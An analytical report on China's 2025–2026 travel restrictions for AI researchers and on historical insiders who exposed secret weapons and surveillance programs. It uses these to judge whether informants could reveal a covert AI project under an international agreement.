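Later in March 2025, The Information reported on DeepSeek, whose R1 model had made it famous two months earlier. Three people familiar with the company said its executives had forbidden some research and development staff to travel abroad freely. Two other people said the Zhejiang government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person.

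According to The Decoder's account of the story, DeepSeek employees working on AI models also had to surrender their passports. The Decoder does not say whether DeepSeek, its parent hedge fund High-Flyer, or an official keeps them. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time and High-Flyer about 200, but nobody has said how many gave up a passport.

The executives who announced the rule may have been protecting their own trade secrets or passing on a government instruction. If the government ordered it, an engineer who wants to leave China for good could not end the restriction by resigning.

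### The exit ban on the Manus founders

The Beijing developer of the AI agent Manus launched it in March 2025 and moved its headquarters and team to Singapore that July. In December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for a reported $2 billion.

In March 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave the country, although both were based in Singapore. The *Financial Times* reported this, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

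On April 27, the commission announced that its investment-review office had prohibited the takeover and ordered the parties to undo it, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations, after Meta's acquisition deal ordered*.

The authorities relaxed the exit ban as the deal collapsed. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) says the *Financial Times* reported in mid-August that Beijing planned to lift the ban. Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, a Hong Kong report on the same story, says Xiao had told employees he would soon return to Singapore. Manus resumed independent operations on September 1, and Xiao was in Singapore on September 28 for the launch of a new version. In October, a person familiar with the matter confirmed that the restrictions on both founders had ended, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元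 创始人肖弘已解除边控*.

### Approval before travel

In late May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun requiring selected AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before traveling abroad. Those contacted included startup founders, researchers and executives. Officials selected people based on their perceived importance to the country, rather than on rank or employer alone. The Straits Times carried the report as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*.

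China has for years restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state-owned companies. Extending such limits to private companies was unusual. Some private-sector engineers already had to tell the authorities about foreign trips but did not necessarily need permission.

Bloomberg could not establish how many people the approval rule covered or which jobs might be added. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions. Bloomberg also gave no figures on refusals, so it is unclear how strict the rule is in practice. It would work much like a ban if officials usually refused requests, but would mainly give them a record of trips if they approved nearly all of them.

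On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the limits had spread to families, in an article carried by Business Standard as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives whose work officials considered vital to state security now needed Beijing's approval even for short trips. Two people said that government departments had already notified several of those affected, and the plan was to add more names over time. It was unclear whether the rule applied to the families of everyone on the list. The ministry again did not respond. This appears to be the most recent report of new limits.

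### What changed in the retelling

Bloomberg's May report says that state-owned companies hold the passports of their senior executives and of Communist Party officials. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026), a *Fortune* newsletter, adds academics and public-sector employees to that list. Neither text says that AI staff at Alibaba had to surrender their passports, though a hurried reader could infer it. The reports of AI staff at private companies surrendering passports concern DeepSeek in 2025.

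At least one headline also described a permission requirement as a ban. The Slovenian magazine Monitor titled a 2026 article *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*, which means that top AI experts may not travel abroad, but the article itself says they need approval.

Bloomberg also wrote that the limits were not necessarily linked to the Manus affair. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), an article for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, restated this more firmly, saying that no evidence showed Manus had directly caused them.

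### The September 2026 exit and entry rules

The State Council, China's cabinet, approved new entry and exit regulations on June 29, 2026. Premier Li Qiang signed them on July 22, and they took effect on September 15, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Many of the regulations' 19 articles deal with agencies that help people get visas and travel documents.

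The most important clause for AI staff is the last paragraph of Article 4 in the official text, Xinhua's *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026). In translation, it provides that the Commerce Ministry and other State Council departments "may decide not to permit" Chinese citizens to leave the country if they "violate provisions on export control, technology import and export administration and the like" and "may endanger national industrial security or technological security".

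Article 4 also allows exit bans for certain passport and border offenses and for crimes abroad that harm national security. Those bans last between six months and three years, while the technology clause sets no time limit.

Two other articles would make secret travel harder for an informant:

- Article 3 requires travelers to give a true and lawful reason for their trip. Officers may question them and ask for documents or electronic data, and may stop anyone who makes a false statement from leaving. Anyone who writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy.
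- Article 6 normally requires the authorities to give a banned person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. They may leave the person uninformed if telling them could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

An engineer might therefore not learn of a ban until they reach the airport. An engineer who applied to attend a conference but really planned to meet a foreign official would presumably be giving a false reason for the trip, which would be enough to stop them from leaving.

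Specialists disagree about the scope of the technology clause. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the law firm Han Kun, say the clause requires an actual violation and that the authorities cannot ban someone just because of their job or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises on export controls, reads the clause more broadly in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026). It links the clause to the Manus case and sees a clear legal basis for bans on people who may threaten national security, whether or not they have broken a specific law.

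The Chinese wording supports Song and Guan, because it refers to a violation as well as a possible danger. But they also point out that an older law already allowed exit restrictions on other grounds, so a narrow reading of this clause would not protect everyone who obeyed the export rules. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that officials can define security offenses vaguely and adjust them easily. He told AFP that outsiders would learn how China uses its "wide remit" only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

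The new rules do not explain the approval system that Bloomberg described. They do not require AI staff to get approval for each trip, and they do not mention relatives. Bloomberg reported the approvals more than three months before the rules took effect. The legal basis for the approvals is unknown. China's secrecy law requires people in posts that handle state secrets to get permission to travel. Officials may have put some AI jobs in that category, but no one has reported that they did.

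### The October draft list of controlled technology

The technology clause depends on what counts as an illegal export, and China has proposed expanding that category. On October 16, 2026, two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. Of these, 23 involve AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

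For large models, the draft covers unpublished weights, source code, architecture designs and training methods. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains that a model would fall under the rule if it met any one of three tests:

- its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model;
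- it ranks among the world's ten best on measures such as performance, use or safety.

ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model that met the first test and four that met the second. The third test is vague enough to cover many more. The ministries allowed a month for comments but required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies immediately.

The draft concerns technology, but it matters for travel because breaking technology-export rules can now lead to an exit ban, so a longer list would probably give officials more grounds for keeping researchers in the country. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether conversations, remote access or portable devices could transfer controlled technology abroad, and to get a legal review before an employee joins a foreign competitor.

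The same reasoning could apply to an informant. If an engineer explained an unpublished training method to a foreign official to prove that a laboratory was building forbidden agents, Chinese authorities could treat the explanation as an illegal technology export. The draft exempts technology that is already public, such as a published model, so the legal risk would be greatest for work that nobody outside the laboratory had seen.

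The draft would also cover cases like Manus by requiring an export license to transfer Chinese technology to a foreign owner, even if the company had first moved its headquarters abroad.

### Why China might limit travel

The best-supported reason for the travel limits is fear of technology leaks. The *Journal*'s account of the 2025 advice and both Bloomberg reports mention it, and it is the stated purpose of the technology clause. UDN's *中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門* reports that, according to Chinese officials, some people had left the country improperly and then illegally transferred technology to foreigners. The officials also cited cross-border gambling and telecom fraud, so technology was only one reason for the regulations. The government's English announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), does not mention the technology clause.

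Researchers recruited by foreign employers take their knowledge with them, which gives China a practical reason to stop them before they settle abroad. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, about 90% of Chinese researchers who went to the United States for a doctorate have historically stayed long term.

Yet China tightened its limits while it was keeping more of its researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang report that Chinese institutions employed 11% of a sample of leading researchers at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2019 and 28% three years later. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September 2026, more elite AI researchers worked in China than in the United States. Officials may feel that they now have more to lose. Damien Ma, who directs Carnegie China, doubted that restrictions were the best way to keep people, and Nusca quotes him as saying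 that "carrots are more important than sticks".

Fear of detention fits the 2025 advice well, because the advice concerned the United States and its allies. It explains the approval rule less well, because Bloomberg describes that rule as covering foreign travel in general. Officials might still worry about arrests in third countries, like Meng's in Canada, but neither Bloomberg report gives this as a reason.

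The best explanation for the Manus bans is that the authorities wanted leverage over the takeover. They imposed the bans while investigating the deal and lifted them as the parties undid it. Manus also had fewer technical secrets to protect than a company like DeepSeek. Lizzi C. Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told Lianhe Zaobao that Manus has no large model of its own and makes its money by putting existing ones to better use. Officials may also have wanted both founders available for questioning. Neither motive explains the approval rules at Alibaba and DeepSeek, where no comparable takeover was under way.

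No report so far says that any of these companies has a covert program. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many models, so anyone can download and study them. This is evidence of openness about those models, but it reveals little about other projects. Companies that publish weights usually keep their training data and code private, as ChinaTalk notes, and a company could release one model while working on another in secret. Hidden work is therefore possible, but the published reports make sense without it, because the companies' private methods would be worth protecting in any case.

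### What the limits could mean for informants

None of the reports examines how the limits would affect someone who wanted to expose a hidden program, so the rest of this discussion is inference.

The approval rule would probably reduce private meetings abroad. A researcher with permission can still attend a conference, but officials know the dates and destination in advance and can ask about the trip afterward. An informant who expects those questions may decide that even a short conversation in a hotel is too risky. Colleagues on the same trip could also deter such meetings.

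The family rule addresses one of the main weaknesses of an approval system. Without it, an executive allowed to attend a meeting in Singapore could send the family on holiday nearby, and none of them would have to return. If officials must approve each relative's trip, they can make sure someone stays in China. They would not have to threaten anyone, because the executive would understand the risk. The rule would also make it harder for a spouse to carry a message out of the country.

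How much this matters depends on how many people the limits cover. In another version of the freight laboratory example, 25 of the 500 insiders are important enough to be on a government list, and there are no other controls. These 25 know more and travel more than their colleagues, so each is five times as likely to produce a convincing report. The expected number of reports from the whole staff is the same as before.

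| Effect of the travel limits | Chance of three years without a convincing report |
|---|---|
| No limits | 22% |
| The 25 become half as likely to produce a report | 26% |
| The 25 can no longer produce one at all | 30% |
| All 500 become half as likely to produce one | 47% |

In this example, silencing every senior person protects the laboratory less than a weaker control on the whole staff. A list of founders and top researchers would leave most potential informants unrestricted, while a rule like DeepSeek's could affect far more of them if it covered most of the research staff. Nobody outside China knows the numbers in either case, so an outside government could not tell which row is closest to reality.

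The limits could also make some people more willing to talk. Officials choose whom to restrict by their importance, so any resentment would be among those who know the most. But these people often also have the most to lose, including money, status and influence over their own research. Bloomberg has warned that the restrictions could hurt recruitment and have a chilling effect on the industry, but its reports do not quote any affected researcher by name.

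There is a little evidence that talented people are still applying for jobs in China. Xiao, who had recently regained the right to leave, said Manus received more than a thousand résumés within a day of launching its new version in September. All 17 jobs it advertised in October were in Beijing. Most applicants were probably too junior to expect travel limits, so their interest is weak evidence of how senior researchers feel.

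According to Bloomberg, the limits may force engineers with global ambitions to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers. Those who left early would be less useful as informants. For example, a junior engineer who left the freight laboratory in 2026 could not describe agents that the laboratory began training in 2028.

The Manus case could also discourage emigrants from returning. Xiao and Ji were living in Singapore when officials summoned them to Beijing, and they then could not leave China for months. A researcher abroad who knew something damaging would have good reason to refuse a similar summons. Foreign officials could still contact a researcher who stayed away, although concern for relatives in China might keep the researcher quiet.

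## When insiders exposed secret programs

No insider has yet exposed a covert AI program, so evidence about how well personnel controls stop informants has to come from other kinds of secret programs. The table compares six that insiders revealed to a foreign government, inspectors or the press.

| Program and insiders | Approximate staff | Years hidden before the disclosure | Controls in force | Where the insider was | Who received it | What outsiders already suspected |
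|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (Fuchs, Hall) | 130,000 at its peak | Under 2 | Background checks, compartments, mail censorship | United States | Soviet intelligence | Soviet spies had reported British bomb research |
| Soviet biological weapons (Pasechnik, Alibek) | 65,000 | About 15 | Staged access, closed cities, KGB surveillance, few trips abroad | France; United States | Britain; United States | A weapons program, especially after an anthrax outbreak in 1979 |
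| Israel's Dimona nuclear site (Vanunu) | 2,700 | Nearly 30 | Vetting, compartments, secrecy pledge | Australia and Britain | *The Sunday Times* | That Israel had nuclear weapons |
| Iraq's weapons programs (Kamel) | Thousands in nuclear work alone | About 10 for biological weapons | Security services, threats to relatives | Jordan | UN inspectors and foreign intelligence | Most of the biological program |
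| Soviet and Russian Novichok nerve agents (Mirzayanov) | No reliable figure | About 20 | Vetting, First Department, travel limits | Moscow | Russian press | A large chemical arsenal, but little about the new agents |
| US bulk surveillance (Snowden) | 30,000 in the NSA | 6 for PRISM | Clearances, polygraphs, network monitoring | Hong Kong | Journalists | Warrantless surveillance, from press reports since 2005 |

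The staff figures count everyone in the organization, but far fewer people knew the secret. Other insiders had already revealed parts of the Iraqi and American programs. The Soviet biological case is the closest to the problem of verifying an AI agreement, because a state was breaking a treaty in laboratories that also did legitimate work.

### How the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons program

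The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons, but it doesn't provide for inspections. By the time it came into force in March 1975, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that made medicines and vaccines and secretly developed weapons. Smithson drew on interviews with more than 100 Soviet bioweapons scientists for *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. She estimates that the whole program employed about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians in 40 to 50 facilities, with roughly 30,000 of them at Biopreparat.

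Most scientists joined to do what looked like ordinary research on bacteria or viruses. They noticed that they were not supposed to talk to people in the laboratory next door and that some nearby buildings had unusual security. Managers then let the best of them into the secret in stages. At the second of four levels of access, managers told scientists that their research had a military use but said it was purely defensive. At the third, scientists learned that the work was offensive, and at the fourth they learned details of particular weapons. Very few people knew everything that went on even in their own institute.

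The KGB watched the staff constantly, and only a handful of the most trusted could go abroad. Employees earned good salaries and could use special shops and holiday resorts. According to Smithson, many objected to the work but believed that quitting would have extreme consequences. They also had nobody to complain to, since censors controlled the press and the parliament approved whatever the Communist Party decided.

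The KGB gave staff a reason to think their work was justified by telling them that the United States was still developing germ weapons. In fact, the United States had ended its program in 1969. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that all the former weapons scientists he and a colleague interviewed had attended KGB briefings that made this claim. Some found it crude, but others may have believed it.

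Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, said in his first interview that he did not know the work broke a treaty until after he had defected (Urban, 1993, *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible in a program where people were told so little.

### Why the earlier evidence had not settled the matter

In April 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which had a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

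In March 1980, the U.S. Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* traced the outbreak to an accident at the military facility and found a "high probability" that the facility still had an active weapons program. The State Department dissented. It agreed that the accident involved biological warfare stocks, but those could have been old, and it saw too little evidence that the site was currently producing weapons.

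The human sources were weak too. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against germ weapons, to examine the evidence. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, Meselson doubted the sources, which were mostly second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors, because the reports contained no sign of intestinal anthrax. The 1986 memo *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance with the BW Disarmament* records that émigrés also blamed an accident at the military site. The émigrés were right about the accident. In the 1990s, Meselson led the research that showed the victims had been downwind of the facility.

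By the second half of the 1980s, British defense intelligence firmly believed that the Soviet Union had a large offensive program. Christopher Davis, who worked there and later debriefed Pasechnik, says in PBS Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that his colleagues had "quite a lot of the bones" but lacked detail about the weapons, and that academics strongly criticized their conclusions. Because accusing a superpower of breaking a treaty was a serious step, governments wanted to be very sure first.

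Satellites could not provide that certainty. Smithson explains that bioweapons facilities have few distinctive external features, and that the fermenters inside can make either vaccines or anthrax. Western governments needed someone who knew what the buildings were for.

### The trip to France

Pasechnik began planning to defect in 1988 but had never received permission to go abroad, according to Saxon's (2001) *New York Times* obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected*. He got his chance in 1989, when a French laboratory equipment manufacturer invited him to visit.

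Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, approved the trip. He defected himself three years later and became known as Ken Alibek. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, Alibek recalls remarking on Pasechnik's hard work and telling him that Paris would be nice. Pasechnik had also told him that he was going through a strange time in his life and did not know whether he had accomplished what he wanted. Alibek thought little of it and did not report the conversation.

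Pasechnik traveled with a colleague from his institute. Late in October, his deputy called to tell him about an urgent meeting of directors near Moscow. Pasechnik said he would fly home a day early and suggested that the colleague stay on. The next morning the colleague found him fully dressed in bed, with cigarette ends all over the floor, although he didn't smoke. Pasechnik hugged him and used the Russian word for a final farewell. When the colleague landed in Moscow, Pasechnik's wife was waiting at the airport for her husband, who had contacted the British embassy in Paris.

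He defected despite three of the usual precautions: officials had to approve the trip, a companion went with him, and his wife stayed behind. Alibek writes that no scientist or technician had defected before in Biopreparat's fifteen years.

Published accounts disagree about when and where Pasechnik defected. Zilinskas dates the defection to March 1989, Saxon's obituary of Pasechnik places him in Toulouse that summer, and Urban describes a business trip to Britain. Late October and France are the best supported, because Alibek places the events around a conference he had called himself, and *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) also gives October.

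### What the disclosure achieved

Davis and his colleagues questioned Pasechnik for months. They learned that the program was enormous and that part of it was strategic, meaning that the weapons could change the outcome of a whole war. On May 14, 1990, the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. (Alibek remembers this as late 1989, but Hoffman cites a Soviet official's notes of the meeting.)

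The Soviet government continued to lie. Hoffman published the talking points Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze used with his American counterpart that August, which include "We have no biological weapons." Biopreparat had been preparing for inspectors since 1988, with a manual of answers for staff to memorize and blueprints for a fictional biodefense plant. After Pasechnik left, a committee decided to destroy all traces of secret defense work at his institute.

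In January 1991, a British and American team visited four sites. Davis recalls asking for light in a dark steel chamber and being told that the bulb was missing or the switch was broken. The inner door had heavy dents, apparently from explosive tests. His hosts said that workmen had hammered it because it did not fit. The team left more suspicious, but without an admission. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the offensive program in April 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

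For over two years, the public heard nothing about Pasechnik. A former senior American official told Alibek that the two governments expected private pressure to work and feared an open quarrel would hurt other arms control talks and weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In Alibek's view, keeping the matter private gave the program two more years to develop weapons. An informant can therefore fully convince a foreign government without prompting it to act in time, and outsiders who rely on news reports may wrongly conclude that no insider has come forward.

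Alibek's own departure began with another official trip in December 1991, when he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons program there. He told The Independent that he then realized he had spent 17 years doing what he should not have done. He resigned, came under surveillance, and left for the United States in 1992 as the old system was collapsing.

Alibek knew far more than Pasechnik because he had access to the entire program, but parts of his account were hearsay. One critic told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that Alibek sometimes had no direct knowledge of what he claimed, such as that Soviet scientists had put Ebola genes into smallpox. Alibek answered that he had based those comments on Russian scientific articles. Even a very senior defector may mix secondhand information with firsthand knowledge.

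### Dimona, Iraq and the NSA

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site from 1976 to 1985. Security officers knew about his left-wing politics and had questioned him, but he still brought in a camera and took about 60 photographs. After losing his job, he traveled to Australia and contacted *The Sunday Times*, which flew him to London. The newspaper had nuclear scientists check his pictures before it published his story in October 1986. American intelligence had long believed that Israel had the bomb, but the photographs showed how far its production had advanced.

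Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome before his story was published, drugged him and took him to Israel, where a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. A travel restriction on former staff, like the one in China's secrecy law, could have kept him in Israel. Security officers knew about his politics but kept him on, so vetting would have helped only if they had acted on what they knew.

Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs and was married to Saddam Hussein's daughter, defected to Jordan in August 1995 with his brother and their wives. Iraq had first admitted producing biological agents five weeks earlier, after UN inspectors traced its imports of material for growing bacteria, but it still denied putting the agents into weapons. After Kamel left, Iraqi officials admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents and led the inspectors to a large collection of documents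 at a chicken farm.

The inspectors deserve much of the credit, and Smithson uses the Iraqi case to show that biological inspections can work. Kamel's departure made the remaining lies risky because Iraqi officials couldn't know what he would say. A defection can therefore lead to the exposure of more than the defector reveals.

Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. In 2002 and 2003, American officials cited his defection as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons but did not mention this statement. After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles. Governments may believe only the parts of a report that fit what they already think. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after he was promised a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

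Edward Snowden contacted journalists through encrypted messages while working for an NSA contractor in Hawaii. He told his supervisor he needed time off for medical treatment and flew to Hong Kong in May 2013. The US government revoked his passport in June, after the first stories appeared. The documents he copied mattered because earlier press reports, including a 2006 account by a telephone company technician, had described parts of the surveillance without comparable proof.

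### Spies who never needed to leave

Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two physicists on the Manhattan Project, gave bomb designs to Soviet intelligence during the war. Fuchs, a German refugee and former Communist activist, had begun passing on British bomb research in 1941, before the American project started. When he arrived with a British team, the Americans accepted the British vetting. Hall was 19 when he approached Soviet representatives in New York while on leave from the Los Alamos laboratory.

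Soviet intelligence supplied couriers, so neither man had to go abroad, and exit controls would have made no difference. The laboratory censored mail and divided work into compartments, but it couldn't easily detect an employee meeting a stranger in another city. Counterintelligence was also split between the army and the FBI, which did not get along.

Fuchs and Hall differ from the informants that an AI agreement would rely on. They were not reporting a violation, and the Soviet Union wanted their information so that it could build the weapon itself. It needed thousands of pages of technical detail and could use them without revealing their source. An AI verifier might need only an address and a description of the work, but would eventually have to persuade other governments. A state also has a much stronger case for stopping someone like Fuchs than for stopping a whistleblower.

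### The man who spoke at home

Vil Mirzayanov worked for 26 years at the Moscow institute that developed the Novichok nerve agents. He ran a department that protected the institute from foreign espionage. His first article, published in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991, attracted little attention, and he lost his job a few months later. In September 1992, he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, wrote a second article, accusing Russia's military chemists of developing a new class of weapons while the government negotiated a ban.

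The security service arrested Mirzayanov that October for revealing state secrets. He went on trial behind closed doors in January 1994, but prosecutors dropped the case in March after protests in Russia and abroad. He later moved to the United States.

Mirzayanov's arrest made his claims more credible, because prosecuting him for revealing a secret amounted to admitting that the secret existed. *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (2016), an account of dissident scientists in Russia, quotes an observer who thought the case might force people to conclude that Mirzayanov was telling the truth.

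Vladimir Uglev, one of the weapon's chief designers, spoke out in early 1993, after Russia had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. He relied on his immunity as an elected council member in the closed city of Shikhany. Mirzayanov had no such protection, but both men could find Russian newspapers willing to publish them. Before the late 1980s, Soviet censors would have stopped the articles. Their cases are therefore better evidence of what insiders can do in a weakened state than of what happens when they speak up under full Soviet control.

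The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect only in 1997, so Mirzayanov's main charge in 1992 was that the government's actions contradicted its promises, not that it had breached a treaty in force.

### What the cases have in common

Five of the eight insiders were outside the program's country when they told their story: Pasechnik, Alibek, Vanunu, Kamel and Snowden. Fuchs, Hall and Mirzayanov were inside it. Going abroad helped, though Snowden had contacted journalists before he left Hawaii.

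All eight had official access to secrets, so screening had failed to exclude any of them. Four held senior posts: Pasechnik directed an institute, Alibek was second in command of Biopreparat, Kamel ran the Iraqi programs and Mirzayanov headed a security department. Senior people know more, are more believable and can arrange travel more easily, and they may supervise the controls themselves. Pasechnik needed Alibek's permission to travel, but hardly anyone in Iraq could have stopped Kamel at the border.

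It is harder to say which control failed. Fuchs's Communist past and Vanunu's politics were visible warnings, which suggests that screening failed. Workplace surveillance missed Vanunu's camera, Snowden's copying, and the meetings with Soviet couriers. Exit control failed most directly with Pasechnik, because the system worked as designed and the responsible official approved his trip. It also failed to stop Alibek and Kamel. Vanunu and Snowden faced little exit control, since both could board a plane.

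In most of these cases, outsiders already suspected something. The insider turned a disputed suspicion into a detailed account that others could check. Informants are therefore more useful to a verifier who also has inspectors and satellites than to one who hopes they will reveal a program nobody has noticed.

### Why known failures are a poor test

Everyone on a list of successful informants got past every control they faced, which makes all the controls look weak. Suppose 100 applicants to secret programs would be willing to talk. Screening keeps 80 of them out, surveillance stops 15 of the remaining 20, and exit control stops 3 of the last 5. A historian who studies only the two who succeed will find that every control failed every time, although together the controls stopped 98 people.

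The list also cannot show that exit control is the weakest of the three. Most known informants left the country, but many more people may have tried to leave and failed, or never tried because they expected to fail. Comparing the controls would require records of those people too, and few such records exist.

The six programs are also a small, hand-picked set of famous cases and, like Grimes's three, leave out any program that nobody exposed. Evidence about the Soviet program has the same gap, as Zilinskas notes that nearly all of it comes from the civilian staff of Biopreparat. None of the military officers and officials who ran the program has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or was offensive. Smithson estimates that about 15,000 people worked on the military side.

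An insider can also disclose a program to a foreign government without the public finding out. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center, and the public learned its main secret only in the 1970s. But one of them, John Cairncross, gave decoded messages to the Soviet Union during the war. Some programs that appear never to have leaked may have had a recruited source whose name is still classified.

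With these reservations, the Soviet case gives another estimate of the defection rate to use in the silence formula. If 65,000 people had an even chance of producing one important defector in fifteen years, the yearly defection rate was about 0.7 per million people, roughly a sixth of the lowest rate Grimes found. If only 5,000 of them understood the purpose, it was about 9 per million. At either rate, the chance that all 500 insiders at the freight laboratory would stay silent for three years is better than 98%.

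### What carries over to AI teams

Several features of the Soviet case would probably recur in a covert AI program. Chips, like fermenters, have innocent uses. Managers could tell most of the staff that the work was defensive, and they would have ordinary reasons to send senior people abroad, such as buying equipment or meeting other researchers.

People on the edge of the program might guess the truth and say nothing, as Soviet diplomats did. Alibek recalls taking an official reply to the Western protest to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov told him that nothing in the reply was true and then signed it.

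AI teams are much smaller than Biopreparat, so fewer people could come forward. But many AI researchers have studied abroad, have friends in other countries and could easily find work there. Pasechnik, by contrast, was past fifty when he first travelled abroad. Soviet controls kept biologists isolated from the start of their careers. Such controls would be harder to impose on people who already have foreign contacts, unless a state recruited its covert team separately.

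An AI laboratory could also hide evidence more easily than a biological weapons site could. Inspectors at Soviet sites could still see test chambers and a dented steel door after the staff had prepared for their visit. An AI laboratory that expected inspectors could delete its agents' code or move it to another site. A defector from an AI program would therefore need to bring stronger proof than Pasechnik did.

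The greatest difference between the Soviet program and a secret AI project may be time. The Soviet program ran for about fifteen years before its first important defector left, and foreign experts first entered the four sites about fourteen months later. If a secret AI project could give a state a decisive lead within two or three years, a defector's report that took as long would come too late to prevent it.

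## Whether the controls themselves give a program away

Outsiders sometimes learn about personnel controls within months, while a defector may not come forward for years. Bloomberg reported China's approval rule for AI staff while officials were still deciding whom else it should cover. A foreign government might take such a rule as a sign of hidden work, but whether it should do so depends largely on how many honest laboratories have the same rule.

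### What counts as an indicator

Armed forces worry that their own precautions will give them away. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operations Security* (2016), which contains the American military's doctrine on preventing this, defines an indicator as information from visible actions and open sources that an adversary can piece together to estimate a force's intentions, capabilities or activities. It calls each observed instance of an indicator an "indication". If the freight laboratory collects its engineers' passports, the practice is an indicator, and each case that outsiders hear about is an indication.

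The doctrine gives indicators five characteristics. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Characteristic | Meaning | At the freight laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | What makes a sign recognizable, especially if it is unusual and stays the same | New engineers hand in their passports, which few software companies require |
| Associations | Links between the sign and other information | The same engineers go through loyalty checks usually meant for weapons scientists |
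| Profile | All the signatures and associations that an activity normally produces | Freight-software companies send staff to trade fairs and advertise their jobs |
| Contrasts | Differences between the normal profile and current behavior | Forty engineers stop going to trade fairs in the same spring |
| Exposure | When, how long and how often outsiders can see the sign | One canceled trip means little, but two years of refusals are easy to notice |

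An analyst can use associations to draw conclusions about things nobody has seen. In the doctrine's example, someone who spots equipment for servicing strategic bombers at a fighter base concludes that bombers are there or on the way. A freight planner who needs the same travel approval as a nuclear scientist would be similarly out of place.

According to the Joint Chiefs' doctrine, contrasts are the most reliable means of detection because an analyst only has to recognize a change, not understand it. The Joint Chiefs cite no measurements for this, so it is a professional judgment. If they are right, a passport rule introduced last month deserves more attention than one that is twenty years old. Analysts also come to treat a sign they have seen for a long time as part of the normal profile, which makes it less striking.

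Security measures can themselves be indicators. The doctrine's examples include visible or unusual security around a development project, new off-limits areas, orders recalling people from leave, and the arrival of a team that checks for such indicators. Camouflaging a previously unprotected building can suggest that military action is coming.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American planners prepared the air campaign inside the headquarters of the Saudi air force, in a group that grew to about 30 people. The group was so secretive that it became known as the "Black Hole". Most of the staff at the US Air Force's regional headquarters learned the plan only a few hours before the attack. The nickname suggests that colleagues knew something important was going on, even though they did not know what. According to the doctrine, security around development projects likewise "highlights their significance",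 but the doctrine does not suggest that it shows what the projects are for.

### The physicist who noticed missing papers

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov concluded from missing publications that other countries were secretly working on an atomic bomb. Two years earlier, he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without a neutron striking them. He was serving in the armed forces when some recent foreign journals happened to reach him, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) says he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on nuclear fission for two years.

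Fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics in 1939, so its disappearance from journals stood out. American physicists had begun withholding papers in 1940 to keep them from Germany. This protected their results, but an expert reader could infer from the missing papers that they were hiding something.

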